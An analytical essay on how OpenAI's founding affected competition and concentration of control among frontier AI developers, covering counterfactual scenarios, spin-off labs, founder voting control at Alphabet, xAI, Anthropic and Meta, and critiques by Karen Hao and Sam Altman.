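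The best evidence against a lasting Google monopoly is that Google published its most important invention, the transformer, in 2017. The paper described the design well enough for others to build on it, and OpenAI did so within a year. The design was already public by the time anyone knew how valuable it would become. Google probably didn't foresee that value in 2017, so the paper doesn't prove that Google would have kept publishing.

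All eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, eventually left Google, and some of them started AI companies. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019, and Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Both companies were founded before ChatGPT was released, so its success cannot explain why they were started.

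But neither company became a frontier developer. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire Shazeer back. For years people left Google and Google published its methods, but this alone didn't produce a rival of Google's size. A rival also needed investors willing to spend billions of dollars on computing, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was the first of that kind.

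If Google had stayed far ahead, there would be one independent developer at the frontier, or two if Facebook had kept up. OpenAI made the most difference in this case. This scenario is plausible for the early 2020s but less so for a decade or more, because several other companies had the money to compete and a strong reason to try.

### If other companies had caught up anyway

Google would probably have had competitors without OpenAI, and Nvidia would have sold chips to all of them. Facebook had run an AI laboratory since 2013 and, by Sutskever's estimate, had the second-largest collection of GPUs. In 2017, before OpenAI had trained its first GPT model, China published a plan to lead the world in AI. By 2019, Google's products had alarmed Microsoft.

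Researchers outside OpenAI also noticed that larger models work better. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models of many sizes on language, speech and images, and found that errors fell along a regular curve as the amount of data grew. OpenAI published its better-known research on the same subject in 2020.

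Other companies also released public chatbots shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August, and Character.AI opened its service to the public in September. BlenderBot 3 made little impression and Character.AI was mainly for entertainment, but even without OpenAI, some company would probably have released a good general chatbot within a year or two.

The argument for OpenAI's importance is that a company can know about a trend without betting its future on it. Baidu had the scaling curves in 2017 but did not build GPT-3. OpenAI showed that a very large language model could do many tasks, and later that the public wanted one. Funding for others quickly followed. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Musk's xAI all started in 2023.

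These dates fit both explanations. A boom attracts new companies no matter who starts it, and if Character.AI had started this one, many of the same founders might have followed a little later. But some of the Chinese laboratories reportedly learned from the outputs of American models. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have had fewer models to learn from, particularly if Google had kept its best ones to itself.

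In this version of history, the frontier might now have four or more independent developers, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and one or two Chinese companies. If so, OpenAI changed which companies lead and when they caught up, but had little effect on how many there are. Most of the developers in this scenario would have been companies that were already large and powerful, which is a different kind of concentration from the one OpenAI's founders worried about.

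### If Google had led but moved more slowly

Google was reluctant to let the public use its chatbots. Only staff and small groups of testers could use LaMDA. After ChatGPT's release, Google's executives told employees that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Rosa Del Mar (2026) reports that DeepMind and Anthropic also held back because their systems could be offensive or make things up. According to Mallaby, they thought it unfair of OpenAI to release ChatGPT with less caution.

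ChatGPT ended Google's caution. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Google's advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Nadella said that month that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard," according to TBPN Digest (2026).

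Competition from OpenAI made Google a faster and more unified competitor. In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. Google already owned both, so the number of owners at the frontier did not change. But two teams with separate leaders and different ideas became one, and Google could give a single project more of its chips.

Without OpenAI, Google might have spent several more years testing its systems before releasing them. That would have given society longer to prepare and researchers longer to work on safety. OpenAI's staff were still debating how fast the AI race could safely go after the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

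But Google could release models slowly and still do research quickly. In 2022, months before ChatGPT, Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. If Google had kept building such models without selling them, outsiders would have known less about its lead, and investors would have had less reason to fund anyone else. Google also had a commercial reason to hold back, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce its income from search advertising. That reason would have lasted only as long as holding back protected its business.

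Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher best known for the forecast *AI 2027*, said in June 2025 that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first, with Google's resources, and to use the lead to make it safe. OpenAI may have disrupted that plan. According to Kokotajlo's remarks, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they didn't trust Hassabis with that much power. Some of OpenAI's staff later lost trust in OpenAI and started Anthropic.

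Kokotajlo was describing the fear among OpenAI's founders that Hassabis would become an "AGI dictator", and their emails confirm that they had this fear. Windows Central presents his remarks as a claim that Hassabis planned to become one, but the quoted remarks are milder. There is no evidence that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator.

The argument for a single careful leader is strong if safety takes time. A developer two years ahead can spend a year on tests and still be first, but one only two months ahead can't. Its competitors are under the same pressure, so each may take risks that all would prefer to avoid. Each new lab founded out of distrust of existing ones reduced the leader's margin.

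The best reply is that Hassabis did not own DeepMind. Mallaby recounts that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried for three years to separate it from Google, with an offer of $1 billion from Hoffman, and that Google refused. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. A Google spokesperson called his new job an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters.

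The plan therefore depended on Google's owners leaving a careful employee in charge of the most valuable technology in the world. Google might have interfered less without competition from OpenAI, so the events of 2026 don't settle what it would have done. But nothing obliged it to leave him in charge. Kokotajlo does not recommend a single leader now. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his alternative, in which the United States and China would agree to slow down and to spread AI widely, with ways to check compliance.

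| Without OpenAI | Frontier developers in 2026, as a rough guess | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google stays far ahead | One or two | It prevented something close to a monopoly |
| Other companies catch up anyway | Four or more | It brought competition forward and changed who the competitors are |
| Google leads but moves more slowly | One clear leader, with others a year or more behind | It reduced Google's lead but made the race faster |

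Without OpenAI, Google would probably have led for some years at a slower pace, and then Meta, Microsoft or a Chinese company would have caught up once a product showed how much money was at stake. If so, OpenAI spread control of frontier AI earlier, perhaps by several years, but also shortened the time available for safety work. Whether this trade-off was worth it depends on whether AGI would have arrived while Google was still alone at the frontier.

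### Rivals founded by people who left OpenAI

OpenAI may have affected competition more through the people who left than through its own products. Some of its founders and senior staff went on to start four other laboratories.

| Laboratory | Founder and role at OpenAI | Started | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, vice president for research, with his sister Daniela and five others | 2021 | At the frontier |
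| xAI | Elon Musk, co-founder and main early donor | 2023 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | 2024 | Valued at $32 billion in April 2025, without a product |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | 2025 | Valued at $12 billion in July 2025, before its first product |

Anthropic is by far the most important company founded by former OpenAI staff. Its founders include Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and others who had worked on OpenAI's scaling research. TIME reports that they disagreed with OpenAI about safety and how to run a laboratory, even though Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. After OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made such a crisis much less likely there.

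Without OpenAI, Anthropic might not exist either, which would leave only one of the three leading developers. This is the strongest argument that OpenAI made the frontier less concentrated. Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI, and OpenAI's success made it easier for them to raise money. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, when Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was threatening Amazon's cloud business.

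But Amodei had worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016. Without OpenAI, he might have stayed and made Google stronger, or he might have left over a similar disagreement, as Shazeer did. Former Google employees could have founded a laboratory like Anthropic, though they would have had less experience of building and selling a large model outside a giant company.

Helping to create rivals is also different from deserving credit for them. OpenAI trained people who later became its rivals, but it did not want the competition. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. If people start a rival because they think a company has become unsafe or dishonest, the rival's existence is partly evidence against the company.

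OpenAI still deserves some credit, because it did not stop its researchers from leaving with what they knew, and its early publications helped competitors. By helping to produce another counterweight, it did more for its founders' aim than if it had only protected its own position, whatever its managers intended. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI did much to make Anthropic possible but deserves little moral credit for it.

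OpenAI deserves less credit or blame for xAI. Musk was worried about Google before OpenAI existed and had the money to act on it, so he might have started a laboratory anyway. Oddly, xAI's independence has also led to its competitor Anthropic buying computing from SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, equal to 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

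In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), one commentator said that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because its own model, Grok, had not impressed customers. If so, Musk's computers now help Anthropic stay at the frontier more than they help xAI reach it.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have famous founders and each raised at least $2 billion, but there is no public sign that either has reached the frontier. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open-weight models that other organisations have trained. Several of the company's founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Both laboratories might one day compete at the frontier, but so far they have not made control of the best models less concentrated.

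### Who controls the rivals

The number of companies doesn't measure how many people make decisions inside them. In 2016 Musk didn't want one company or a small group of people to control advanced AI, but several of OpenAI's main competitors are each controlled by a small group.

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten, and Class C none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. According to Alphabet, Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Brin 25.3%, so together they can outvote everyone else. The shares that give them this power make up only about 6% of the company's stock.

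Other shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, can object but cannot win a vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) analyses a June proposal to give every share one vote, which received 31% support. If every Class B share voted against it, about 96% of the remaining votes were in favour. Page, whose attitude to AI helped persuade Musk to start OpenAI, still has more votes than any other shareholder.

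Musk has more control over xAI than Page has over Google. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) states that SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares elect most of its board. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put Musk's share of the votes after the public offering at about 82.4%. Only the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls them, so critics of the arrangement concluded in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can't be removed unless he votes for it.

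Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October for its public offering, describes two special shares or groups of shares:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.
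- A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Buyers of ordinary shares will hold the other 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warns them that they generally won't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so their large investments give them little formal power over Anthropic.

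*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the seven founders can't agree, the votes of the founders' share split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and the same 50.1% of the votes.

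Anthropic's structure is more balanced than Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI. Musk would have started with a majority of the board, whereas Anthropic's founders can choose only a minority of the directors. But Anthropic's trust is small, and no public body elects its members. In October it had four members, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat.

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Number of people |
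|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | About 11 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4, with one seat empty |
| Alphabet (Google) | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 |

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds more than half of its votes but owns less than 15% of its shares. About 19 people can choose most of the directors at the five companies. Control is least concentrated at OpenAI by this measure, although nearly all the Foundation's directors also run the company they supervise.

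Founder control is common in American technology companies. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A founder with secure control can delay a dangerous model without fearing a shareholder revolt. But the founder can also release one, and nobody inside the company can overrule the decision.

The table also exaggerates what these people can do. They depend on suppliers, on governments, and on staff who can leave, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023 after the directors fired Sam Altman. Because they compete with one another, users could switch to Claude or Gemini if Musk made Grok worse to promote his own opinions. A person who controls one of five similar laboratories has much less power than someone who controls the only laboratory with AGI.

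Competition protects the public less when those in control want the same thing. They might all prefer light regulation or refuse to slow down, and the public could not choose otherwise through the market. Chinese developers are independent of this group, and their open weights let others run models without permission, but they answer to a government that can restrict what they release.

Musk argues that the world needed a counterweight to Google and that his partners turned OpenAI into a closed company for their own profit. When he announced his plans for xAI in 2023, he presented it as a third option besides Google and OpenAI. His claim that a counterweight was needed is reasonable, and OpenAI did abandon much of what it had promised. The best reply to the rest of his argument is that he has not followed his own principle. He left OpenAI partly because the others would not give him control,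 and he now has more formal power over a frontier laboratory's parent company than Altman has ever had over OpenAI.

That reply shows that Musk is inconsistent, but he could still be right about OpenAI. If xAI's models caught up, customers would still have one more independent developer to choose from. But Musk's vote decides everything at xAI, and OpenAI's other founders objected to his 2017 plan because it would have given him the same control.

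### Whether several AI empires are better than one

The journalist Karen Hao argues that more companies of this kind would not solve the problem. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares OpenAI and its competitors to colonial empires because they take people's writing and images without permission, rely on badly paid workers and use large amounts of land, energy and water. They also employ so many leading researchers that they influence what the public knows about AI. In her account, each company justifies its growth by the need to defeat a worse empire, as OpenAI did when it was founded to counter Google.

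Hao's examples include workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour sorting violent and sexual text so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid it. She argues that none of this was inevitable. OpenAI chose to pursue progress mainly by making models bigger, and its success led the rest of the industry to do the same. Smaller systems for specific purposes, such as a speech recogniser that a Māori broadcaster built with its community's consent, need far less data and computing power.

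On this account, OpenAI made control more concentrated even as the number of developers rose. If AI had continued to improve through clever methods on modest computers, universities and small companies could have stayed at the frontier. Once staying there cost billions of dollars, only a handful of organisations could afford it.

The best reply to Hao is that large models would probably have become dominant without OpenAI. Google was building them, Baidu had measured the benefits of scale in 2017, and companies adopt methods that work. Some of Hao's own evidence supports this, since the data centre that residents opposed in Cerrillos, Chile, was Google's. OpenAI probably only made giant models arrive sooner. Hao's comparison also leaves out an important difference, which is that customers can often switch to another chatbot, unlike colonies under an empire.

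That answer does not help the Kenyan workers or the writers whose books the companies used, because they were never customers. Hao is right that competition between developers mainly protects people who can switch to another developer. Those who supply the data, labour or water need laws, unions or other ways to refuse.

According to Wheatley, Altman said in an August 2026 interview that fear of losing control of AI could lead to a few companies or people controlling it. He said people who are very frightened of this may feel "a need to protect the world" and be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. He said the better approach was for society and the models to "evolve together".

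Wheatley reads this as a criticism of Amodei, who has called for more government regulation and warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Altman has a point. Safety concerns led to the singleton plan, which proposed putting one laboratory in charge, and strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply with them.

But Amodei's remedy would give authority to governments, which voters in a democracy can replace, and in 2015 Altman himself proposed a regulator for the most powerful AI. Control can also become concentrated without public fear of AI. OpenAI kept its best models closed partly for competitive reasons, and computing costs exclude most newcomers even where no law does. A government with the power to block a dangerous model could restrain the roughly 19 people who choose the boards of the largest American developers, including OpenAI's.
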